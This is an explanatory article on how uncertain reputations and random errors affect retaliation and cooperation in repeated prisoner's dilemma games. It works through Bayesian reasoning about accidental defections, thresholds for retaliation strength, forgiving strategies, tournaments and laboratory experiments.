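# Uncertain reputations and weaker retaliation in networked cooperation games

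## What does it mean for a neighbour's reputation to be uncertain?

People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and because anyone who takes without giving can expect the same treatment back. Economists study this with simple laboratory games that volunteers play for money. In each round, players can look up what others did in earlier rounds before deciding whether to help them at a small cost. This record of past choices serves as a player's reputation. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines reputation as shared information about a person's qualities, including cooperativeness.

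A neighbour's reputation is uncertain when the record of their behaviour may not show what they did or intended. Outside the laboratory, such records are rarely exact. A colleague who claims to have been too ill to help may or may not be telling the truth, and a clumsy act may have been well meant. In the main experiment on the effects of this uncertainty in a network, *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022), groups of twelve students played a repeated cooperation game with and without random errors in their actions.

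### The game

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. These are the points a player earns in the version that Gallo and colleagues used:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | −5 |
| Player defects | 5 | −3 |

Two players who have no link with each other earn 0 from each other.

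Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and −3 instead of −5 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets −3, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

In the table, each link in effect starts a player at −3, and cooperating means paying 2 to give the neighbour 8. Mutual cooperation yields −3 − 2 + 8 = 3, and the other three cells follow in the same way. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study of pairs, used the same gift of 8 for 2 in the treatment where cooperation paid best, but its players started from 0. Taking 3 points off every cell leaves the choice between cooperating and defecting unchanged. It does lower the value of a link, so that even a defector loses by having a defector for a neighbour, whereas two defectors who start from 0 are no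 worse off together than apart. Gallo and colleagues chose the negative payoffs because players in earlier network experiments, where a link with a defector cost little or nothing, ended up with too many links.

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, but repeated play can make cooperation more profitable. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. A player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 6 in every later round, as the payoff per round falls from 3 to −3. Experimenters make the game open-ended by having the computer end it with a fixed probability after each round. If the game continues with probability δ, a player can expect δ/(1−δ) further rounds, so the threat of retaliation is enough to deter defection when 2 ≤ 6δ/(1−δ), which holds once δ reaches one quarter. Fudenberg and colleagues set δ at 7/8, so a player expects seven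 more rounds, and defecting on such a partner gains 2 points and loses 42 on average.

All of this depends on the partner responding to defection. Against someone who always cooperates, defection earns 2 extra points every round with no later penalty. Repetition makes it possible for self-interested players to sustain cooperation, but doesn't guarantee it, since two players who both expect permanent defection have no reason to cooperate.

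### Two ways to punish a neighbour

In a network, each player has links with several others, and in the main experiment a player must choose one action for all of them at once. A player who retaliates, by defecting in response to others' defections, therefore also hurts any neighbours who cooperate. Suppose Ann has five neighbours, of whom four cooperate and one, Ben, defects. If she cooperates, she earns 4 × 3 − 5 = 7 points. If she defects and the others behave as before, she earns 4 × 5 − 3 = 17. Ben loses 8 points from her defection, but so does each of the four cooperators, who may well defect in response.

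Ann's other option is link punishment, which means cutting her link with Ben or, if they had none, declining to form one. Cutting it raises her earnings from 7 to 12 and lowers Ben's by the 5 points he was making from her. This hurts Ben less than retaliation would, but it hurts nobody else. A player can end a link alone, while a new link needs the consent of both sides, but the computer offers these choices only to some randomly drawn pairs in each round. Ann may have to wait several rounds for the chance, and until then she can punish Ben only by retaliating.

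### Three ways a record can mislead

Suppose now that Ben's record shows a defection in the last round. The record may mislead Ann in different ways, depending on where the error occurred.

One possibility is an execution error. Ben chose to cooperate, but the computer carried out a defection instead, and the defection is what counts for points and what others see. The record is accurate about what happened to Ann but wrong about what Ben intended. Gallo and colleagues give an example from cybercrime, where someone who buys stolen credit card numbers that turn out not to work cannot tell whether the seller made them up or the police stepped in.

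Another source of uncertainty is observation error. Ben chose to cooperate and did cooperate, but the signal that reaches Ann reads "defect", so her record is wrong about what he did as well as what he intended. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports on two-player games with this kind of error, in which each signal was correct nine times in ten.

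Ben may also have defected and then falsified the reputation that others see. Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, let participants pay to look more cooperative. Such falsification makes players look better, whereas chance errors can make them look better or worse.

The main experiment uses execution errors. The computer changes each intended action to its opposite with a probability of 15% (the error rate, ε). All players know this rate. Ben learns when the computer has changed his own choice, but Ann sees only his last five actual actions, not his intentions.

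A player who intends to cooperate in every round has a clean five-round record only 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power), so a single defection is weak evidence of bad intent. Four or five defections out of five are much stronger evidence, since such a player would have them in only about two records in a thousand. Even then, Ann cannot be sure that Ben is a cheat, because his record does not show what his neighbours had done to him. Someone who has spent five rounds retaliating has the same record as someone who set out to exploit everyone.

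### Why the kind of error matters

Researchers often describe execution errors in terms of observation. Fudenberg and colleagues introduce their experiment by saying that outside the laboratory actions are often "observed with noise", and then study intended actions that the computer sometimes reverses. Gallo and colleagues follow that design and call it imperfect monitoring. The term is reasonable if intention is what a player is trying to see and the actual action is a noisy signal of it. But it obscures the fact that an execution error, unlike an observation error, also changes the points.

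With ε at 15%, two players who both intend to cooperate earn 2.1 each on average, down from 3. The other cells shrink in the same proportion, to −3.5, 3.5 and −2.1, because errors multiply every number in this table by 1 − 2ε, or 0.7. In terms of the gift, intending to cooperate now costs 1.4 on average and gives the neighbour 5.6. The ratio of benefit to cost is still four to one, but the stakes have fallen by 30%. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, draw the same line in a mathematical model of reputation, where errors of execution scale down the cost and the benefit of cooperating and errors of perception alter only how observers judge the act. (In their model only cooperation can go wrong; a player who means to defect always does.)

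A pure observation error would not change the points Ann earns. That is hard to arrange in a laboratory, since she could work out what Ben really did from her earnings. Experimenters have found two ways round this. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, did not show players their points from each round. Aoyagi and colleagues paid each player according to the signal, so a player who misread cooperation as defection earned less. The cooperator still bore the full cost of cooperating, whereas an execution error that turns cooperation into defection spares the player that cost.

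Games with and without execution errors differ both in what players know and in how much they can expect to earn. Aoyagi and colleagues removed the second difference by keeping expected payoffs the same in all their treatments. In the main network experiment, players without errors received the full payoffs in the table, so some of the earnings gap between its treatments would appear even if nobody behaved differently.

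There is some evidence that the information matters more than the smaller stakes. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) kept execution errors at a rate of one in eight but showed players their partner's intended action next to the actual one. Most participants then responded almost entirely to intentions, and cooperation rose to the level of games with no errors. The errors still changed players' points in that treatment, so lost points cannot be the main reason people cooperate less when intentions are hidden. The experiment separates the two effects cleanly, but it used two-player games, with 84 people in the sessions that revealed intentions, and the results might differ in a network.

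### Who knows what was seen

Game theorists sort repeated games by what players can observe. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees past actions exactly. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same error-prone signals of past actions. Under private monitoring, the signals are also error-prone, but only the player who receives a signal knows what it was. Aoyagi and colleagues built all three versions of one game. Each player saw the other's choice in the perfect version, both signals in the public version, and only the signal about the other player in the private version.

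Moving from public to private monitoring changes the problem a good deal. Under public monitoring, if Ann sees Ben's cooperation as a defection, Ben knows what she saw. When she defects in the next round, he can recognise this as retaliation and wait for it to pass. Under private monitoring, he doesn't know that anything went wrong, so her retaliation looks to him like an unprovoked attack. If he answers it, the two may go on punishing each other over a defection that never took place. Knowing this, Ann has a reason to ignore the bad signal.

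Gallo and colleagues classify their experiment as public monitoring because everyone sees the same record of actual actions. The only private information is what each player intended.

### Retaliation strength

To say that retaliation weakens, one needs a measure of it. Retaliation strength is how much likelier a player is to defect after seeing a defection than after seeing cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues call this quantity responsiveness and Kayaba and colleagues call it retaliation intensity; both define it through cooperation rates, which gives the same number. Here is an invented player in two settings:

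| | Defects after seeing cooperation | Defects after seeing defection | Retaliation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact records | 10% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Uncertain records | 25% | 55% | 0.30 |

With uncertain records, the player's retaliation strength has halved, yet the player defects more often than before on a neighbour who appears to have cooperated. This is possible because retaliation strength measures the difference between a player's responses to apparent cooperation and apparent defection, not how cooperative the player is overall. A player who always cooperates and one who always defects both score zero, because neither responds to what others do. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last observed move, scores one, the maximum.

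A player with several neighbours has no single action to respond to, so the measure of retaliation is the slope relating the player's chance of defecting to the share of neighbours they saw defect in the previous round. If Ann defects 10% of the time when none of her neighbours defected and 40% of the time when half of them did, the slope is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. A steeper slope means stronger retaliation.

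The question is whether this response weakens when records become uncertain, and if so, why. Doubt is a good reason to let a defection pass, because it may have been an accident and retaliating could start a needless quarrel. But each defection that goes unanswered makes deliberate defection less risky, and without a credible threat of retaliation, a player can defect and keep the 2-point gain. Experimenters have tested this with and without errors, in pairs, in networks where players can cut links, and in groups whose members can pay to punish one another. A flatter slope in their data might mean that people have become more patient with defectors, or only that errors have blurred the link between what one player does and what another responds to.

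## How strongly should a player react to a defection that may have been an accident?

Suppose again that Ann sees Ben defect in a game where the computer reverses 15% of choices. She has a reason to react less strongly than she would if the records were exact, because Ben may have meant to cooperate. But she also has a reason to react more strongly, because errors partly hide Ben's choices, so any given reaction does less to discourage him from defecting on purpose.

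### The chance that Ben meant it

Let m be the share of rounds in which Ben intends to cooperate. A defection can reach his record in two ways. He may choose to defect and have the computer carry out his choice, which happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − ε), or he may choose to cooperate and have the computer reverse it, which happens with probability mε. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a seen defection was intended is

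(1 − m)(1 − ε) / [(1 − m)(1 − ε) + mε].

If Ben intends to cooperate 60% of the time, the probability that his defection was deliberate is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09), or about 0.79. If he intends to cooperate 90% of the time, it is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135), or about 0.39. So Ann should read the same defection as probably deliberate in the first case and probably accidental in the second. The odds are even when m, the rate at which Ben intends to cooperate, is 85%, the same as the computer's accuracy.

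Suppose Ann defects with a probability equal to the chance that Ben meant to defect in the last round. With exact records, her retaliation strength is 1. With errors, and a Ben who intends to cooperate 90% of the time, he meant to defect in 39% of the rounds where she sees defection and in 2% of those where she sees cooperation. Her retaliation strength is the difference between the two, 0.37. It is 0.69 if he intends to cooperate 60% of the time and 0.22 if he intends to 95% of the time. Her view of deliberate defection is the same in every case, but errors weaken her response because they weaken the evidence that Ben meant to defect. The effect is largest in a cooperative group, where most defections are accidents.

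This calculation treats Ben's intention in each round as a separate draw. If people differ more sharply, a second defection is very informative. For example, if one person in ten always intends to defect and the other nine always intend to cooperate, the chance that Ben is a defector is 0.39 after one defection, 0.78 after two in a row, and 0.95 after three. A player who waits one round before reacting loses little and learns a lot.

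### How much retaliation makes cooperation pay

Bayes' rule gives the probability that Ben meant to defect, but not how Ann's reaction will affect his later choices. To work that out, we can swap the roles, so that Ann is deciding whether to cooperate and Ben responds to her last action with retaliation strength r.

Write c for the cost of an act of cooperation and b for its benefit to the other player, 2 and 8 points in the main network experiment. With errors, choosing to cooperate costs Ann c(1 − 2ε), or 1.4 points, on average. It also makes Ben 0.7 more likely to see cooperation (85% instead of 15%), so his chance of choosing to cooperate in the next round rises by 0.7r. Each such choice by Ben is worth b(1 − 2ε), or 5.6 points, to Ann, provided there is a next round, which has probability δ. Cooperation pays when δ × 0.7r × 5.6 is at least 1.4. In symbols, the condition is δrb(1 − 2ε)²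 ≥ c(1 − 2ε), which simplifies to

r ≥ c / (δb(1 − 2ε)).

The sum ends with the next round because Ben looks only at Ann's last action and she can leave her own later choices unchanged.

With c/b at one quarter and δ close to 1, the minimum retaliation strength is 0.25 without errors and about 0.36 with ε at 15%. With δ at 7/8, it is 0.29 and 0.41. Errors shrink the cost and the benefit of cooperation by the same factor, which cancels out. The remaining factor of 1 − 2ε arises because Ben can't reliably tell what Ann chose, so the formula is the same when the only errors are in observation. With δ close to 1, the threshold reaches 1 when ε is 37.5%. Above that error rate, no strategy that responds only to the last action can make cooperation worthwhile.

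Here r describes what Ben chooses. Execution errors also affect what he does, so if one counts his actual actions, his reaction is weaker by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, and the threshold in those terms stays at c/(δb) whatever the error rate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses this second convention for games of unlimited length, so its threshold is c/b. The paper simulates a population of selfish learners who repeatedly adjust their responses in whatever direction raises their own payoff. A learner gains by cooperating more if its partner's retaliation strength is above c/b, and by cooperating less if it is below. When all the learners adjusted at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection. When their speeds varied enough, it ended at a strategy with a retaliation strength of exactly c/b, because learners facing strong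 retaliators profit from becoming more forgiving until retaliation has weakened to the threshold.

Kayaba and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way. They write it as g / (δ(2p − 1)(1 + g)), where g is the cost of cooperating, 1 + g is the benefit and p is the accuracy of the signal, so 2p − 1 equals 1 − 2ε. They were looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can gain by leaving, in which players sometimes forgive a bad signal at random. A player who maximizes their payoff will choose at random only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Each player's retaliation must therefore make the other's expected return from cooperating equal to its cost. Aoyagi and colleagues derive the same result from the values of the continuing game.

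Indifference also helps when monitoring is private and Ann cannot know what Ben saw. If both actions always give her the same payoff, she doesn't need to know. The threshold is then the maximum retaliation strength as well as the minimum. If Ben retaliated more strongly, Ann would do best to cooperate after every signal, and Ben could then defect without retaliation. For the payoffs that Kayaba and colleagues used, the equilibrium retaliation strength is 0.235 when signals are right 90% of the time and 0.94 when they are right 60% of the time, but their participants retaliated less when signals were less accurate.

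The two calculations can conflict. Ann's evidence-based retaliation strength was 0.37 when Ben intended to cooperate 90% of the time, barely above the minimum of 0.36. At 95% it was 0.22, which is too weak. If everyone in a very honest group reacts only as strongly as the evidence of intent warrants, players start to gain from defecting deliberately. Such a group can therefore deter deliberate defection only if its members sometimes retaliate for what was probably an accident.

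### Why tit-for-tat breaks down, and how to repair it

Tit-for-tat, which has a retaliation strength of 1, easily deters defection, but an accident can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose Ann and Ben both play it and the computer turns one of Ann's cooperative choices into a defection. In the next round, Ben copies the defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. Then Ann copies his defection while he copies her cooperation, and so on. Kayaba and colleagues call this the "death spiral". In the main network game, the two players take turns earning 5 and −5, which averages 0, the same as having no link.

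Another error can end the alternation, but it may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. Over a long game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four cells of the payoff table, so they cooperate half the time and earn 0 on average. This happens at any error rate above zero, though it takes longer at lower rates. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Laboratory games are short enough to soften the effect, though at an error rate of 15% per player, both players avoid errors in only about 72% of rounds.

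The same fragility appears in evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread through a population. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), repetition strongly favoured cooperation among players who respond to the last move in a fixed way, but any error removed the advantage. Among players who respond with some probability, the advantage shrank gradually as errors became more common.

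Molander's remedy was to forgive some defections unconditionally. A player of generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, so the retaliation strength is 1 − q. The highest q that still makes cooperation worthwhile is 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε)). With c/b at one quarter and δ close to 1, a player can forgive 75% of defections when records are exact, but only 64% when ε is 15%. Two players who forgive 64% of defections cooperate in 80% of rounds, compared with a maximum of 85% for two players who always intend to cooperate. They earn 1.8 points a round each, compared with 2.1 for unconditional cooperators and 0 for tit-for-tat players.

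Molander added that a player can be generous in this way without risk of exploitation. This is true in that a partner who always defects earns 1.8 a round, the same as by cooperating. But the generous player's earnings fall from 1.8 to about −3.1, which is worse than mutual defection. The strategy removes a selfish partner's reason to defect, but protects poorly against one who defects for other reasons. It helps to forgive slightly less than the formula allows, so that the partner earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

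A population may not come to adopt generous tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin recount Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulations, in which players copied successful strategies. Most populations ended in unconditional defection. In some, tit-for-tat became established first, and its generous version, which could resist defectors, then replaced it. Strict retaliation was useful in those populations as a transitional stage.

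Noise limits forgiveness in the same way when people judge each other by how they treat third parties. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) models a population that meets in random pairs, whose members see their own encounters exactly and everyone else's with errors. A player who relies only on direct experience can forgive up to 1 − c/(δb) of defections. For a player who relies on observing others, the limit in a large population approaches 1 − c/(b(1 − 2ε)). This limit depends on the error rate, ε, but not on the chance of meeting the same partner again, δ, because many other people are watching. Observation allows more forgiveness than experience only when δ is below 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 15%, people who are more than 70% likely to meet again can forgive more if they rely on their own dealings.

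### Waiting for a second defection

A player can also wait for better evidence before retaliating, rather than forgiving at random. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after seeing two defections in a row. Someone who always intends to cooperate will accidentally defect in 15% of rounds but twice in a row only about 2% of the time, so this strategy seldom punishes such a player. Kayaba and colleagues also list a harsher version, which retaliates for two rounds after two defections in a row.

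Leniency of this kind spreads the reaction over several rounds, so the figure to compare with the threshold is the total amount of retaliation that one extra seen defection sets off. These are the totals for a partner who otherwise intends to cooperate, with ε at 15% and δ close to 1, where the minimum is 0.36:

| Strategy | Retaliation set off by one extra defection | Rounds spent punishing a steady cooperator |
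|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 15% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 64% | 0.36 | 5.4% |
| Two defections, one round of retaliation | 0.30 | 2.3% |
| Two defections, two rounds of retaliation | 0.53 | 4.2% |

Waiting for two defections and then retaliating twice deters defection more than generous tit-for-tat and punishes cooperators less often, because it directs retaliation at the records most likely to belong to real defectors. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only once, doesn't quite deter a single deliberate defection, which gains 1.4 points and loses 1.2 in expected retaliation. Against it, defecting all the time still scores worse than cooperating, but defecting occasionally scores better.

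These totals are averages over all the records a partner might have, but a partner can choose when to defect. If Ann defects only when her last actual action was cooperation, she sets off retaliation only if an accident follows. The total then falls to 0.28 for the harsher version, so she gains by defecting. Three rounds of retaliation after two defections would raise the total to 0.41 and deter her even with this timing. A player who is slow to punish therefore needs to punish for longer.

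A contrite player who knows that their own defection was an accident accepts the retaliation that follows and keeps cooperating. If Ben defects by accident, Ann loses points in one round, Ben loses points in another when she retaliates, and then both cooperate again, each about 6 points worse off. Retaliation against a deliberate defector stays at full strength. Contrition works only if Ben knows that something went wrong, so it doesn't help under private monitoring. In a network, retaliating also harms Ann, because her other neighbours see only that she defected.

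Nowak's later work supports a slightly longer memory. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), strategies that considered the last two rounds evolved to correct mistakes and return to full cooperation in large populations. However, many of those simulations used an error rate of 0.01%, far below the 15% in the main network experiment.

### Trigger strategies and the folk theorem

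A trigger strategy switches from cooperation to punishment when a signal crosses a threshold. The harshest version, grim trigger, defects permanently after one bad signal. If records are exact, two players using it never have to punish each other, but noisy public monitoring eventually produces a bad signal even when both cooperate. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that with an error rate ε of 10% and δ of 0.9, two grim-trigger players get only 37% of the gain from full cooperation, because each round has a 19% chance that at least one signal is wrong and cooperation ends.

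A milder trigger does much better. If each bad signal ends cooperation with a probability of only about 5%, settled by a random draw that both players see, the players get 91% of the gain. For the payoffs in that experiment, this probability is just enough to deter defection. Making the game more likely to continue doesn't recover the other 9%, because the players could trigger punishment less often but would lose more from each breakdown.

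In a 1984 cartel model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high. They can see the market price but not each other's output, and the price also falls when demand is weak. When the price drops below a set level, every firm raises output for a fixed number of periods and then cuts it again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all of them know this, so they know that a low price comes from weak demand and not from a deliberate defection. They still have to start the price war, because cheating would pay if low prices went unpunished.

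Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that noise need not prevent cooperation if players are patient enough. A folk theorem shows that almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Their version covers games with error-prone public signals, and its main condition is that the signals can distinguish one player's deviation from another's. This matters because punishments that hurt everyone waste points, as in the trigger example above. To do better, players need to penalise the suspect and favour the injured party, so they have to know which is which. The main network experiment gives each player a separate record, so every defection can be traced to a player. In a market with a single price, however, the price can fall by the same amount whichever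 firm overproduces.

The theorem establishes that good equilibria exist, but not which one people will reach. How patient players must be depends on the error rate, so a game that continues with probability 7/8 may support cooperation when signals are accurate but not when they are poor. The theorem applies to signals that everyone shares, and private signals required separate proofs. It also doesn't determine how strongly players should retaliate, since equilibria with very different reactions can produce the same average payoff.

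### Tournaments with errors

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma without accidental moves, and tit-for-tat won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. They then reversed each move with a probability of 1%, which produces about three accidents in a match of average length. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, tit-for-tat lost first place, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking rose to the top.

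One program that overtook tit-for-tat, written by Otto Borufsen, plays much like it but has routines for quickly getting out of alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative, and if so it starts to defect.

The tournament lends less support to generosity. The winner under noise cooperated in 61% of moves, less than the average entry and less than tit-for-tat's 70%. This is partly because the entries are fixed programs that never learn, so a player can gain by exploiting weak ones in ways that would fail against people who adapt. Knight and colleagues point out that many of the entrants would have built in some forgiveness had they known about the errors. Alternating defections also reduce scores less under Axelrod's payoffs. Two players who alternate defections earn 2.5 points a round each instead of 3, whereas in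 the main network game they earn 0 instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues added 209 modern strategies, the best of the original entries came fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%.

### What theory predicts

A player who starts with strong retaliation can relax it a good deal when errors appear. In a two-player game with c/b at one quarter and δ close to 1, a player who lowers retaliation strength from 1 to 0.5 still makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner and loses far fewer rounds to accidents. But errors raise the minimum strength needed to sustain cooperation from 0.25 to 0.36, so a player who was at 0.3 with exact records needs to react more strongly, and one who drops to 0.2 gives others a reason to defect. The figures differ for a player whose single action reaches many neighbours. An average strength above the minimum isn't always enough, since a partner may be able to defect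 when retaliation is least likely.

Too much leniency may not do harm at once. While most players cooperate, one who never retaliates does as well as one who does, so leniency can spread. Cooperation usually broke down in Nowak's simulations because players who had been returning defection for defection gradually became too lenient, which let defectors spread.

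## Do people retaliate less in two-player games when actions are seen with error?

In most of these experiments, people retaliate less when actions are seen with error, but patience is the main cause only when errors are rare. In those games, players often keep cooperating after an apparent defection. When signals are poor, many players stop cooperating even with partners who seem to cooperate, which also lowers retaliation strength.

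### Small errors

Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people at Harvard, who each played a series of repeated games with different partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment. The computer reversed one choice in eight. When the gain was 8, the researchers also ran sessions in which it reversed one choice in sixteen, or none.

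They measured leniency after a partner's first defection, in games where both players had cooperated until then, by counting how often the other player still cooperated in the next round. For forgiveness, they looked at players who had started out cooperating, met a defection and then defected themselves, and counted how often these players returned to cooperation in the next round. These are the results for the gift of 8, from each session's last four games:

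| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 58 | 90 |
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Players retaliated at once against 58% of first defections when there were no errors, 23% when the error rate was one in sixteen, and 34% when it was one in eight. Leniency and forgiveness were both highest at one in sixteen. Cooperation rose slightly between no errors and one in sixteen, which could easily be chance, then fell by 23 points at one in eight. The authors call the greater leniency and forgiveness at the lower error rate surprising. This may be partly chance, since neither measure differs significantly between the two error rates at the usual 5% level. Players at the higher rate also met more real defectors, because an estimated 23% of players there always defected, compared with 5% at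 the lower rate.

Many participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had let a first defection pass because they took it for an error. Participants were also more lenient when there was more to gain. With an error rate of one in eight, leniency was 63% to 67% for gifts of 4, 5 and 8 points, but much lower for the gift of 3, where always defecting earned the most (29% in the paper's table and 17% in its text).

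The researchers simulated games between the strategies they thought people were using, and the more patient strategies earned more. With a gift of 8 and an error rate of one in eight, tit-for-two-tats earned an average of 29.7 points a game against the estimated mix of opponents, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting.

Errors can even make a lenient strategy more stable. One version of grim trigger defects for good only after two rounds in a row in which either player defected. Without errors, a partner can defect in the first round and then cooperate without being punished. With errors, an accidental defection by either player in the next round would end cooperation permanently. When each choice has a one-in-eight chance of going wrong, at least one player's choice does so in 23% of rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, for the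 gift of 8, it is an equilibrium for both players to use this strategy if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

### How researchers infer strategies from choices

Nobody sees a player's strategy, only a list of choices. The usual way to work backwards is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher writes down a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but sometimes slips. If β is the probability that a player does what their strategy prescribes, and m of their n choices agree with it, the probability that the strategy would produce those choices is

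β^m × (1 − β)^(n − m).

For example, suppose a player makes 32 choices, of which 30 fit tit-for-two-tats and 26 fit tit-for-tat. If β is 0.9, tit-for-two-tats is 9⁴, or about 6,600, times more likely to have produced them. The researcher doesn't have to assign each player to a strategy, and instead finds the β and the share of players using each strategy that together make everyone's choices most likely. Players' own slips come on top of the errors that the computer adds. In the noisy sessions with the gift of 8, β was about 0.91.

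Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and it recovered the shares well. But it can only give weight to strategies on the list, so if the true one is missing, its share goes to the listed strategy most like it. The method also requires data on how players react to different situations. If two players cooperate in every round, their choices fit tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation equally well. Errors help because they show how people respond to defections that would otherwise never happen.

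The researchers estimated that lenient strategies (those that don't defect after a single defection) made up 40% of play without errors, 82% at an error rate of one in sixteen, and 63% at one in eight. More than half of the 40% was unconditional cooperation, which is hard to tell from tit-for-tat in games with few defections, so the true share of lenient strategies without errors may have been lower.

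### Errors with the same average payoffs

Errors in that experiment also changed what players could earn. Aoyagi and colleagues kept expected payoffs the same across three versions of the game, which they ran with 206 students in New York. The benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost, and signals in the public and private versions were correct 90% of the time. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's true action but drew their points from the same lottery as players in the other two versions.

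Cooperation did not fall when players saw actions with error. Over all rounds of the last four games, players cooperated 46% of the time under perfect monitoring, 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring. In the opening round, the rates were 65%, 73% and 61%. Over all rounds, the difference from perfect monitoring is statistically significant for public monitoring but not for private monitoring.

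Gallo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that cooperation falls when monitoring is imperfect. The rates above, from the 2015 working paper, don't support that, and a later summary of the published article also reports no difference between perfect and private monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues write in the 2019 article's abstract that players sustained cooperation in every treatment and changed their strategies in ways that reduced the effect of noise on efficiency.

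Retaliation was weaker on average when actions were seen with error. Its mean strength across players was 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public monitoring and 0.30 under private monitoring. In theory it should have been stronger with noise, because players who respond only to the last signal would need a strength of 0.29 with exact signals and 0.37 with noisy ones for cooperation to be worthwhile. The result depends on which rounds are counted, however. In the second round alone, retaliation was weakest under perfect monitoring, at 0.18, compared with 0.24 under public and 0.31 under private monitoring, though these differences are not statistically significant.

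The average also hides two changes. This table gives the share of players who cooperated, according to what they had done in the previous round and what they saw their partner do:

| Previous round | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, saw cooperation | 94.6% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Cooperated, saw defection | 41.4% | 55.3% | 46.9% |
| Defected, saw cooperation | 22.3% | 47.0% | 35.1% |
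| Defected, saw defection | 11.4% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

Among players who had just cooperated, retaliation strength was 0.53 under perfect monitoring, 0.37 under public monitoring and 0.45 under private monitoring. Most of the drop comes from players who kept cooperating after an apparent defection. Players who had just defected became more responsive under noise, because more of them returned to cooperation when their partner seemed to cooperate. Both changes made people milder, but the return to cooperation raises average retaliation strength and so hides some of the leniency.

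The estimated strategies are consistent with this. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which both retaliate immediately, had a combined share of 29% under perfect monitoring, 4% under public and 9% under private. About a fifth of players under public monitoring seemed to cooperate whatever happened. Under private monitoring, a fifth appeared to keep a running score, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and to cooperate as long as the score was not negative. Such a player can ignore a bad signal after a run of good ones but will eventually stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting.

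### Poor signals

Kayaba and colleagues tested much noisier signals. In 2006, 108 students in Tokyo played three repeated games in which private signals were right 90% of the time and three in which they were right 60% of the time. About half of the students started with each type. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points and gave the partner 55, and each game continued with probability 29/30. Under these conditions, cooperation could be in players' interest even with the 60% signals, provided that they retaliated almost every time.

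People retaliated less when signals were poor, although equilibrium requires them to retaliate more. Retaliation strength was 0.51 with accurate signals, more than twice the required 0.235, and 0.17 with poor signals, against a required 0.94. These figures pool everyone's choices, which exaggerates the response because cooperative players both cooperate more often and see more good signals. Averaging player by player gives 0.35 and 0.14, which is the same pattern. Cooperation fell from 67% with accurate signals to 36% with poor ones.

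When signals were poor, players stopped rewarding good signals and defected slightly more often after bad ones, so the 0.17 does not show that they tolerated errors. *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) reports a similar result from an experiment with 80 participants at Purdue University. In the noisy version, 36 of them never saw their partner's action. They saw their own payoff, to which the computer had added a random amount between −24 and 24 points, and a rough signal of whether the partner's payoff was above or below a chosen level. A player who cooperated and received 30 points could not tell whether the partner had cooperated and bad luck had cut the payoff, or had defected and good luck had raised it. When the payoff left room for doubt, players misjudged the partner's action about a third of the time.

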